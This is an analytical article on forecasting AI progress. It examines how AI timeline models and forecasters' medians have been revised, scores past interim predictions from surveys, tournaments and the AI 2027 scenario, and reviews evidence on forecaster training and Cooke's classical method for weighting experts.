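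*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also concludes, from early results on a new test, that AI can't yet automate AI R&D. This is consistent with METR's report, since people at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. The dates in 2027 depend on the assumption that AI will soon replace people instead of assisting them.

A large uplift doesn't mean AI can replace a researcher. If AI instantly does 90% of her work and she does the rest at her old speed, she is ten times as fast, but the company still needs her. To make her a hundred times as fast, AI would have to do 99%. The last few percent could include the hardest part of her job, such as deciding which results to believe, or it could be a small remainder that the next model can do. We can't tell from a trend in uplift which is more likely.

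METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, which is some evidence for a short timeline. But its staff changed their view of the possible bottlenecks several times as they received more information, and weren't confident in the final assessment.

### Where judgement enters the models

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its model's settings are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. Sorting the settings into three groups shows where the guesses are.

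| Input | Measured | Fitted | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Past spending and hardware | Growth rate | When growth will slow |
| Time horizon | Results on METR's tasks | Horizon and doubling time | Horizon of an Automated Coder, shape of the curve |
| Coding uplift | Survey answers, timed tasks, merged code | Growth in reported uplift | True uplift today, doubling time used |
| Revenue | Companies' past revenue | Growth per index point | Revenue of a company with an Automated Coder |
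| AI's effect on progress | Index scores of Anthropic's models | Change in their slope | AI's share of the change |
| Research taste | Early test results | – | How fast taste improves, value of better taste |

Every row ends in a judgement, usually about the threshold or the future shape of a curve, so even excellent measurements may not make the date much more certain. For example, a forecaster who spends a month improving an estimate of past revenue still has to guess how much an Automated Coder would earn.

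The authors then adjust the results again. In December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030, but he moved it to mid-2032, partly because the model might contain mistakes and partly because it ignored a possible shortage of training data. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model, from December 2028 to 2030, and was glad he had when the new model gave later dates.

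In August 2026, Brendan Halstead's settings gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the probabilities to 60% and 80%. Kokotajlo made his forecast slightly more confident and moved it forward by a month, because events seemed to be moving at about three-quarters of the speed of the *AI 2027* scenario.

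Adjusting a model's results makes sense when the forecaster knows about something the model leaves out. It can also undo the benefit of a model, because a forecaster who dislikes a result can always think of a missing factor. The group publishes the model's results next to its adjusted forecasts, so readers can eventually compare them. So far, most of its large adjustments have moved dates later, which will look like a mistake if the November forecast is right.

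The final forecasts also depend heavily on the forecaster's judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same program and had access to the same evidence, but in August Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### Learning or instability

The next table shows how two of the medians changed. Dates are for full coding automation unless the table lists another milestone. Kokotajlo's December 2025 and April 2026 medians come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

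| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (explosive speed-up in AI) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | – |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | New model with less early speedup from AI |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount | METR's new tasks and newly tested models |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue methods |
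| November 2026 | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | METR's report on Anthropic |

Frequent changes aren't a fault in themselves. A forecaster who never changed her date while AI improved so much would be ignoring evidence. There is even a rule for how much movement to expect. If she starts with a probability p that something will happen by a certain year, updates it correctly and eventually learns the answer, the squares of her changes should add up to p(1 − p) on average. Suppose she moves from 50% to 25%, then to 45%, 60% and 80%. The squared changes add up to

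0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.20² = 0.165,

which is still below the 0.25 expected by the time the question settles. Her forecasts may look erratic, but they aren't too volatile. The rule only holds on average, so a test of a real forecaster would need many questions.

The April 2026 revision came mostly from new measurements, as one would hope, while the December 2025 revision came mostly from a change of model. Forecasters learn something when they find an error in their own model, but if fixing it moves the date by three to five years, the earlier forecast should have allowed for more uncertainty about the model.

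The December and November revisions also moved in opposite directions on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. If METR is right, the new model was worse than the old one on the question that had changed the forecast most, and Kokotajlo would have done better to trust his intuition. But if METR's estimate turns out to be too high, the group will have replaced a good forecast with a bad one because of a single report.

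The November forecast will be easier to check than most because 2027 is so close. But it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in September Anthropic's chief executive had publicly called for the industry to slow down. If companies do slow down, the absence of a superhuman researcher in 2027 won't by itself show whether the forecast was wrong.

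## How interim predictions about AI have scored

Since 2023, researchers have scored several sets of interim predictions, which are forecasts of milestones nearer than human-level AI. The forecasters included AI researchers, superforecasters and readers of an AI newsletter. Some groups underestimated AI progress and others overestimated it.

### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

In the first AI Impacts survey, machine learning researchers also forecast when AI would be able to do 32 tasks much narrower than HLMI, such as folding laundry, writing Python code and winning at the video game *StarCraft*. Each researcher saw a random subset of the questions (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). One version asked how many years it would be until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than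 a year if it chose to.

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) compares the surveyed researchers' median answers with what AI could publicly do in February 2023, 6.5 years after the survey. Levermore allowed a year for a lab to build the system, so he scored the probabilities for 5.5 years. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9.

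To calculate a Brier score, he rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the researchers had stated. If they gave a task a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, he counted it as 10%. He also counted anything below 10% as 10%. Applying his rule to his list of tasks gives these results:

| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Done by 2023 | Total Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
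| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| **All** | **32** | **10** | **6.80** |

The average penalty is 6.80/32, or 0.21. One version of the post gives this figure and another gives 0.19, but the list of tasks supports 0.21.

A score of 0.21 is hardly better than the 0.215 that a forecaster would have scored by giving every task a 31% chance, the share that AI actually did. Nobody knew that share in 2016, and giving every task a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. The researchers were about right on how many tasks AI would do, but much less successful at predicting which ones.

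Levermore thought that rounding was unfair to them, but it made little difference. Drawing straight lines between the stated probabilities gives 9.2 expected tasks and a score of 0.216.

He also scored altered versions of the forecasts. The researchers would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. When he randomly reassigned the forecasts to different tasks, the score was 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest. But he shuffled the forecasts only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27. With 32 tasks, the researchers' advantage over that average could easily be luck.

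The score also depends on disputable rulings. Three months after the release of ChatGPT, Levermore ruled that AI could not yet write a high school essay that would get high marks. Reversing that ruling would add 0.025 to the average penalty. He thought AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected at generating text and code, but more slowly at games and robotics.

The survey's ten-year mark passed in 2026, but nobody seems to have published a new scoring. One would be a much better test than Levermore's check, because the researchers had given 28 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance within ten years, but only eight by the time of that check. It could also show which of the question's two versions drew the more accurate forecasts where they differed. Researchers who named years gave AI an even chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years, while those who named probabilities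 gave it 27.5%.

### Benchmarks and other measures of progress

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to collect forecasts of AI progress, with prize money for accuracy. The questions covered outcomes from six months to more than six years ahead, and by June 2023, 69 of the 111 had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed the combined forecast at the time each question closed.

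The forecasts were probability distributions over numbers, so Prieto looked at which percentile of the distribution each actual number fell on. With unbiased forecasts, the actual numbers are spread evenly over the percentiles, and half of them lie above the median. This was roughly true of all the questions together, but only because errors in different categories cancelled out. AI benchmark scores rose faster than forecast, while computing hardware and the number of AI papers grew more slowly than forecast. The forecasts for economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, but chance could explain this.

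Prieto was wary of concluding that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind, because some of the other measures had little to do with AI. Several hardware questions concerned the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in any six months depends on conference deadlines. He attributed the largest hardware misses to a rise in the price of graphics chips, probably due to pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

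The AI forecasts were also not very informative. Prieto used a logarithmic score on which higher is better and a uniform forecast, which treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely, gets zero. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus' numerical questions. Each extra point means twice as much probability on the right answer, so the AI forecasts typically gave it about 1.6 times as much probability as a uniform forecast would, and Metaculus' forecasts in general gave it about 4.5 times as much.

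Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus objected that this comparison was unfair to the AI forecasts, because many of them closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual on the site. He also warned against reading too much into the fact that only about 70% of them did better than a uniform forecast. Even someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice does better than a uniform forecast only two-thirds of the time, because the less likely sums come up in the other third of rolls.

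Surprisingly, Prieto found no sign that forecasts made about two years ahead were less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. Questions with more forecasters did not score better either, but even the least popular questions had about 25 forecasters, and adding more people to a group of that size may not help much.

Prieto found no clear bias in either direction in earlier Metaculus forecasts on 34 AI questions from late 2019 and early 2020. The average score on numerical questions was 1.77. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes another early tournament, with an average Brier score of 0.146. That score can't be compared with the 2016 survey's 0.21, because the questions were different and many of the tournament's questions were still open.

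### Superforecasters, experts and simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, answered 172 questions about the near and distant future. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of these questions were known.

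The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. The first three rows cover tests of language models in competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
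| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column suggests that the experts gave the four results together about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. That overstates the experts' advantage, because the results aren't independent. Better language models raise the scores on all three tests and also contributed to the Olympiad result, so each group may have made one large mistake rather than four separate ones.

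Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

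The comparison covered all the topics, not only AI, and many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For example, forecasters had expected the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 or $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, but it was still $7.50. The no-change rule does well on such questions but badly on AI benchmarks, whose scores can double within a year, so the comparison doesn't show that a simple rule is the best way to forecast AI.

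The machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had found similar errors in two smaller contests. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted future scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks and badly underestimated them. Forecasts in his second contest, for 2023, were also too low. Two reviews agree that forecasters underestimated progress but disagree about who did best. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Metaculus' combined forecast and Steinhardt's own were the best calibrated, and the superforecasters on the forecasting platform Hypermind were furthest off. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

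### A year of forecasts by people expecting rapid progress

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited 421 people for the AI 2025 survey through its newsletter and posts on X around the start of 2025. In Epoch AI's analysis, 73% of them said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

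They predicted the best results on five benchmarks by the end of 2025, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the percentage of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The last two columns compare the error of the median forecast with the error of assuming no change. For the benchmarks that OpenAI's o3 model affected, the starting value is the one after o3 was announced.

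| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |
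| Annualized revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion | $25.7 billion |
| Technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The median forecast beat the no-change rule on six of the seven questions, and by a wide margin on most. It lost only on public opinion, which moved slowly.

The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled. Some forecasts were made before OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%, and others were made after. The median of the earlier forecasts was about 30% too low, and the median of the later ones was about 10% too high.

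The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of almost two, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. The correct starting figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. Many forecasters wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold.

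Some forecasters said they expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, a hacking test, because these could attract scrutiny. This may have contributed to their low forecasts, along with a failure to extend the existing trend.

Forecasters could add an 80% interval to each answer. Across the seven questions, about 77% of the 906 valid intervals contained the true value, close to the ideal 80%. But the share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and only 58% for revenue. Everyone was predicting the same seven outcomes, so one surprise, such as the growth in revenue, could make hundreds of people look overconfident.

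The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecast was 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rises happened. The average Brier penalty is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters by.

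Four hundred people did the survey well enough that it was worth repeating. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (Lifland, 2026) invited forecasts of this year's benchmarks, revenue, coding uplift and public opinion until 25 January. The forecasts resolve at the end of December, so nobody can give them a final score yet.

### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* described a single course of events in detail, mostly without probabilities. Its authors therefore measured the pace of real progress relative to their scenario. If real progress takes twelve months to reach a level that the scenario reached in nine, the relative pace is 9/12, or 75%.

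Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that AI progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The results for individual predictions varied a lot:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025. The scenario had predicted a rise from 72% to 85%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
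- OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October 2025, a level that the scenario's leading company had reached in June.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph it had shared.

The average depends heavily on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. The authors averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures because they considered computing power less important for tracking AI progress than the other categories. Weighting every prediction equally would have been just as reasonable.

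Dividing the scenario's timing by the pace of progress gives a new date. *AI 2027* had AI progressing from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At a pace of 65%, those figures become 32 to 51 months, so the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would run from about May 2027 to July 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, and adjusting for this with their model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

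The grade had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. But the group had also removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had a poor result, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Dropping outdated predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it means the two grades don't show how much progress sped up between February and August.

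The group's largest error was predicting that public concern about AI would rise, because the survey it had chosen showed no increase. The scenario also had the Chinese government combining the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. It rated the early-2026 chapter on coding automation much more highly.

A revised baseline complicates the grade for how much AI speeds up research. After *AI 2027* came out, the AI Futures Project concluded that AI had been less useful in early 2025 than it had first estimated. Its estimate for late 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year, which made the prediction look bad even though AI had become more useful in the meantime. A comment on the AI Futures Project (2026) blog suggests that this grade was arguably too harsh.

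The forecasters aren't neutral graders of their own scenario, and the rulings on its qualitative predictions are often a matter of taste. But they published a spreadsheet of their numerical rulings, so others can recalculate the grade. The bigger limitation is that a pace isn't a proper score. A scenario with one value for each date can be too fast or too slow, but it doesn't show how surprised the forecasters should be.

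### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts for 2026 don't resolve until the end of the year, but some have already turned out too low. In April and May, panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already within the range of the medians, with more than seven months left in the year.

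The experts' median implied 1.2 doublings in the 255 days that remained in the year, or one every seven months, which is almost exactly METR's long-run rate. If the 80% horizon had instead doubled every 131 days, the rate METR had published in January for the 50% horizon, it would have grown from 1.5 to 5.8 hours. The panelists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but Mythos Preview would have been less surprising to someone who had simply extended the recent trend.

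In a survey conducted between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

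A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems. The best models had each solved one at the time of the survey, the forecast of 14% amounted to about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of 12 percentage points, and the website also changes the problems over time. The 33% still counts because the question asked for the best score, but calling four more solved problems a four-year leap in programming ability exaggerates the result.

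When questions ask for the best score by a certain date, checking the forecasts early also exaggerates the share that were too low. A record can only rise, so it can pass a forecast months before the deadline, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the deadline has passed. Many of the panel's other predictions for 2026 may prove too high, and the balance won't be clear before January.

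The final time horizon may also be hard to settle. METR released a harder set of tasks in November, and the answer could depend on whether the organisers accept measurements from the new set, the old one or both.

### Which forecasters were too high or too low

The table summarizes the direction of the errors.

| Forecasts | AI skills and benchmarks | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | About right in total, but too late for text and code | – |
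| Metaculus, from 2019 | Too low | Hardware and papers too high |
| Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | Too low | Climate technology too high |
| AI 2025 survey | About right on most, too low on Cybench | Revenue too low, public concern too high |
| *AI 2027* | Too high on SWE-bench Verified | Revenue slightly low, valuation and public concern too high |
| Expert panel, for 2026 | Too low on the two early results | – |

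It was mainly superforecasters and broad panels of experts who underestimated AI progress. Newsletter readers with short timelines came close on most benchmarks, and *AI 2027* predicted more progress than occurred in 2025. We can't tell from the record how much of the forecasters' accuracy came from knowledge, because anyone who was simply optimistic about AI would have scored well in a period of very rapid progress. The same people could do badly if progress slowed. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

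These sets are also far from independent. MATH and MMLU appeared in both Steinhardt's first contest and the 2022 tournament, and the same improvements in language models caused most of the surprises since then. Prieto was 80% confident that Metaculus had so far underestimated progress on benchmarks, but he expected people to have learned from this.

The choice of questions probably matters as much as the choice of forecasters. Organizers prefer benchmarks on which current AI does badly, because these leave room for disagreement. Scores on these benchmarks rise quickly because AI companies work to improve them, whereas no one makes a similar effort to change other forecast quantities, such as the number of Americans who worry about technology. The 2016 survey included robots and video games as well as text, which is partly why its total came out right. A survey with only the text and coding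 tasks would have made the same researchers look too cautious.

Some outcomes were unclear even when there was a definite number to look up. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of dangerous capabilities in April 2025, so the survey's question about that rating had no answer. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks that July, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages, so the starting and final scores came from rather different tests. OpenAI measured FrontierMath's starting score of 24%, but Epoch AI measured the final one and gets lower scores, such as 18.7% for o3. The final RE-Bench score covered only five of the seven tasks.

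Predictions in words are harder to score. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits ten qualitative predictions for 2026, five months before they were due. One was that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a series of AI proofs, the author thought this was clearly wrong, but on closer examination she found it more ambiguous, because neither "able to" nor "top" was defined precisely enough to settle the case.

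### What to publish with an interim prediction

Each year since 2018, the State of AI Report has made about ten predictions for the following year and graded them in the next edition. Of 69 forecasts, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. Publishing the failures is admirable, but readers can't judge how good the forecasts were without a probability for each one. A success rate of 48% is excellent for events that had a 20% chance and poor for events that had an 80% chance.

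The next table shows an invented prediction with everything a scorer would need.

| Part | Example, published 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Best score on version 2 of a named test of AI research tasks |
| Starting value | 41%, measured by the test's maintainers |
| Deadline | Scores they publish by 31 December 2027 |
| Forecast | 10% chance of less than 48%, 50% of less than 63%, 90% of less than 82% |
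| Simple rules | No change: 41%. Last year's rise repeated: 59% |
| Judge | A named person who has made no forecast |
| If the test changes | Use version 2 if the maintainers still run it, otherwise cancel |
| Reasons | Companies have begun to train models on similar tasks |
| Relevance to the long forecast | 75% or more is three times as likely if AGI is close |

The starting value should be recent and come from the same source as the final one. An old revenue figure and a switch from OpenAI's measurements to Epoch AI's both made the AI 2025 results harder to interpret. Stating the highest possible score also helps. The maximum on RE-Bench averages about 1.82, and a few people predicted higher scores, apparently without checking the maximum.

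Forecasters often skip the small precaution of naming a judge in advance. Lifland handled the rulings and chose the scoring method for the AI 2025 survey, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous on its leaderboard, which prevented him from claiming a good rank that he could have influenced. A judge who made no forecast would be better still, especially for predictions expressed in words.

A forecaster should write down the two simple rules when she makes her forecast, because afterwards she may be tempted to compare it with whichever rule did worst. If, over many questions, she can't beat the rule that assumes last year's rise will repeat, she should use that rule and concentrate on the cases where she has a specific reason to expect a change. Her stated reasons then help to find the cause of a mistake, as the explanations for Cybench did.

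The last row determines whether the result will be evidence about the long forecast. Suppose Ana has a median of 2031 for AGI and Ben has 2045. Ana gives a 45% chance to a benchmark score of at least 75%, and Ben gives 15%. If that happens, a reader who had trusted them equally should favor Ana by 3 to 1. If it doesn't, the reader should favor Ben by 85 to 55, or about 1.5 to 1. But if both had given 40%, the result wouldn't help the reader decide which of them is right, however precisely the maintainers measured it. People with different timelines can predict similar benchmark scores, because someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still think that these tests have little to do with replacing workers.

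*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away. At that range the outcome is still uncertain, but a forecaster can go through several rounds while she remembers why she made each forecast. She should publish all her predictions before the first deadline and keep the cancelled and outdated ones on the list, so that anyone can recalculate her score with or without them.

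## Whether training, weighting and short-run records improve long forecasts

A forecaster who has scored her interim predictions can try to learn from her mistakes, and other people can use her record to decide how much to trust her forecast of human-level AI. Large randomised trials have shown that less than an hour of training improves the accuracy of forecasts made a few months ahead. There is much less evidence about forecasts made decades ahead.

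### What an hour of training does

The Good Judgment Project, a team of university researchers, competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Its volunteers answered questions about world politics, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first two years, the questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

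Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe how the team built experiments into the contest. They randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and to receive training or none. The main course took about 45 minutes and taught people to

- find a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past cases, and start from how often the event happened in it;
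- average several estimates from models, polls and experts;
- extend trends when the quantity changes continuously;
- watch for overconfidence and for the habit of looking only for confirming evidence.

The next table shows average Brier scores in the second year, on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. Superforecasters were the top 2% from the first year, whom the researchers grouped into elite teams.

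| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training lowered the score by about 8% among people who worked alone. Working in a team helped more, and training made no consistent difference within teams that year. These comparisons are approximate because people chose which questions to answer, but training and teamwork also improved accuracy when the researchers compared people on the same questions. Calibration and discrimination both improved.

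The project repeated the training experiment in each of its four years, and the trained group's scores were 6% to 12% better. That is a good improvement for an hour of training, but the four-year analysis counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions. If training made weak forecasters more likely to drop out, part of the gain would come from their absence.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principles from their training they had used for a forecast. Forecasts marked as using a comparison class were more accurate than others. Those marked as using a post-mortem, a review of what went wrong earlier, were less accurate, probably because people do post-mortems after making a mistake. Forecasters were scored against others who had answered the same question, so easy questions don't explain the advantage of comparison classes, but better forecasters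 may have used them more.

Forecasters of human-level AI will find it hard to apply the habit of starting from a comparison class. They could compare AI with other technologies that researchers expected within twenty years, with past inventions that changed the whole economy, or with earlier predictions of AI. Each class gives a different starting probability, and forecasters can't learn which one to use from an hour-long training course. Nobody has tested whether such a course improves forecasts that come due ten years later.

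### Feedback without training

Everyone in the tournament, trained or not, could see their own Brier score and a leaderboard. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding training to feedback, not the effect of feedback itself. Feedback alone may have done little, since people who had already taken part for a year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. People who updated their forecasts more often did better, but they may also have been more interested in the questions.

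Software developers get far more feedback than AI forecasters, because they estimate how long a project will take and find out within months. Hannay's *Better Software Effort Estimation* reviews what they have learned from it. Developers generally underestimate, are overconfident, and may judge the same project differently on another day. Their accuracy has not improved substantially in decades, and showing them how their estimates turned out did not by itself correct these problems.

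A formula that Hannay takes from weather forecasting helps to explain this. It splits a forecaster's skill into three parts:

skill = r² − (r − s_F/s_A)² − ((m_F − m_A)/s_A)².

Here r is the correlation between forecasts and actual results, s_F and s_A are their standard deviations, and m_F and m_A are their means. A skill of 1 is perfect, and a skill of 0 is no better than always forecasting the average result.

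Suppose that projects actually take 10 months on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A developer's estimates average 7 months, also with a standard deviation of 4, and their correlation with the results is 0.6. Her skill is

0.36 − (0.6 − 1)² − (−3/4)² = 0.36 − 0.16 − 0.56 = −0.36.

She does worse than someone who says "10 months" every time. But she could fix most of this without understanding projects any better. If she added three months to every estimate and moved the estimates closer to their average, so that their standard deviation fell to 2.4, the last two terms would disappear and her skill would rise to 0.36.

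Getting beyond 0.36 is harder, because she has to raise the correlation. Apart from a small remainder, the correlation is the product of how well the available signs predict the result, how closely the weight she gives each sign matches its real importance, and how consistently she uses them. With invented values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.85, it is about 0.61. She can see from a bad score that something is wrong, but not whether she gave too much weight to the size of the team or too little to the client's habit of changing his mind. If the signs are poor, with a value of 0.3, her skill can't rise above 0.09 even if she weights them perfectly and uses them consistently.

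AI forecasters can make a simple correction for past errors when they predict near milestones, but they can't when they predict the arrival of human-level AI. For example, a group that has repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores can raise its next forecasts, as long as it doesn't assume that the old error will last forever.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

An analyst can also give more weight to forecasters with better records. The Good Judgment Project's most accurate method of combining forecasts did this, but according to Mellers and colleagues, it also gave less weight to old forecasts and moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. Its success therefore doesn't show how much weighting by record contributed.

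The statistician Roger Cooke developed a stricter procedure, known as the classical model, for expert studies of technical risks. It has five steps:

1. The analyst writes test questions from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or will soon, and the experts don't.
2. For each question, every expert gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of being below, a median, and one that it has a 95% chance of being below.
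3. The analyst calculates a calibration score from how often the true values fell in each of the four ranges that these numbers mark off.
4. The analyst calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration is below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. Over many questions, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall in the four ranges. If the actual shares are s₁ to s₄ and the expected ones p₁ to p₄, the analyst calculates

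2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where n is the number of questions, and looks up the chance of a value at least this large in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

For example, suppose Irene and Omar forecast ten benchmark scores between 0 and 100, and both always give a median of 50. Irene's outer numbers are 20 and 80, and Omar's are 40 and 60.

| | Irene | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| True scores in the four ranges | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
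| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 62% | 38% |

Four of the ten true scores fell outside Omar's intervals, when a calibrated expert would expect one. His calibration statistic is 20 × (0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln ⅔) = 6.2, which a calibrated expert would reach or exceed about 10% of the time. His information score compares his forecast with an even spread over the whole scale:

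Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ) = 0.1 ln(0.05/0.4) + 0.9 ln(0.45/0.1) = 1.15,

where rᵢ is the share of the scale that each range covers. Omar's intervals are much narrower than Irene's, so he keeps a substantial weight despite being overconfident.

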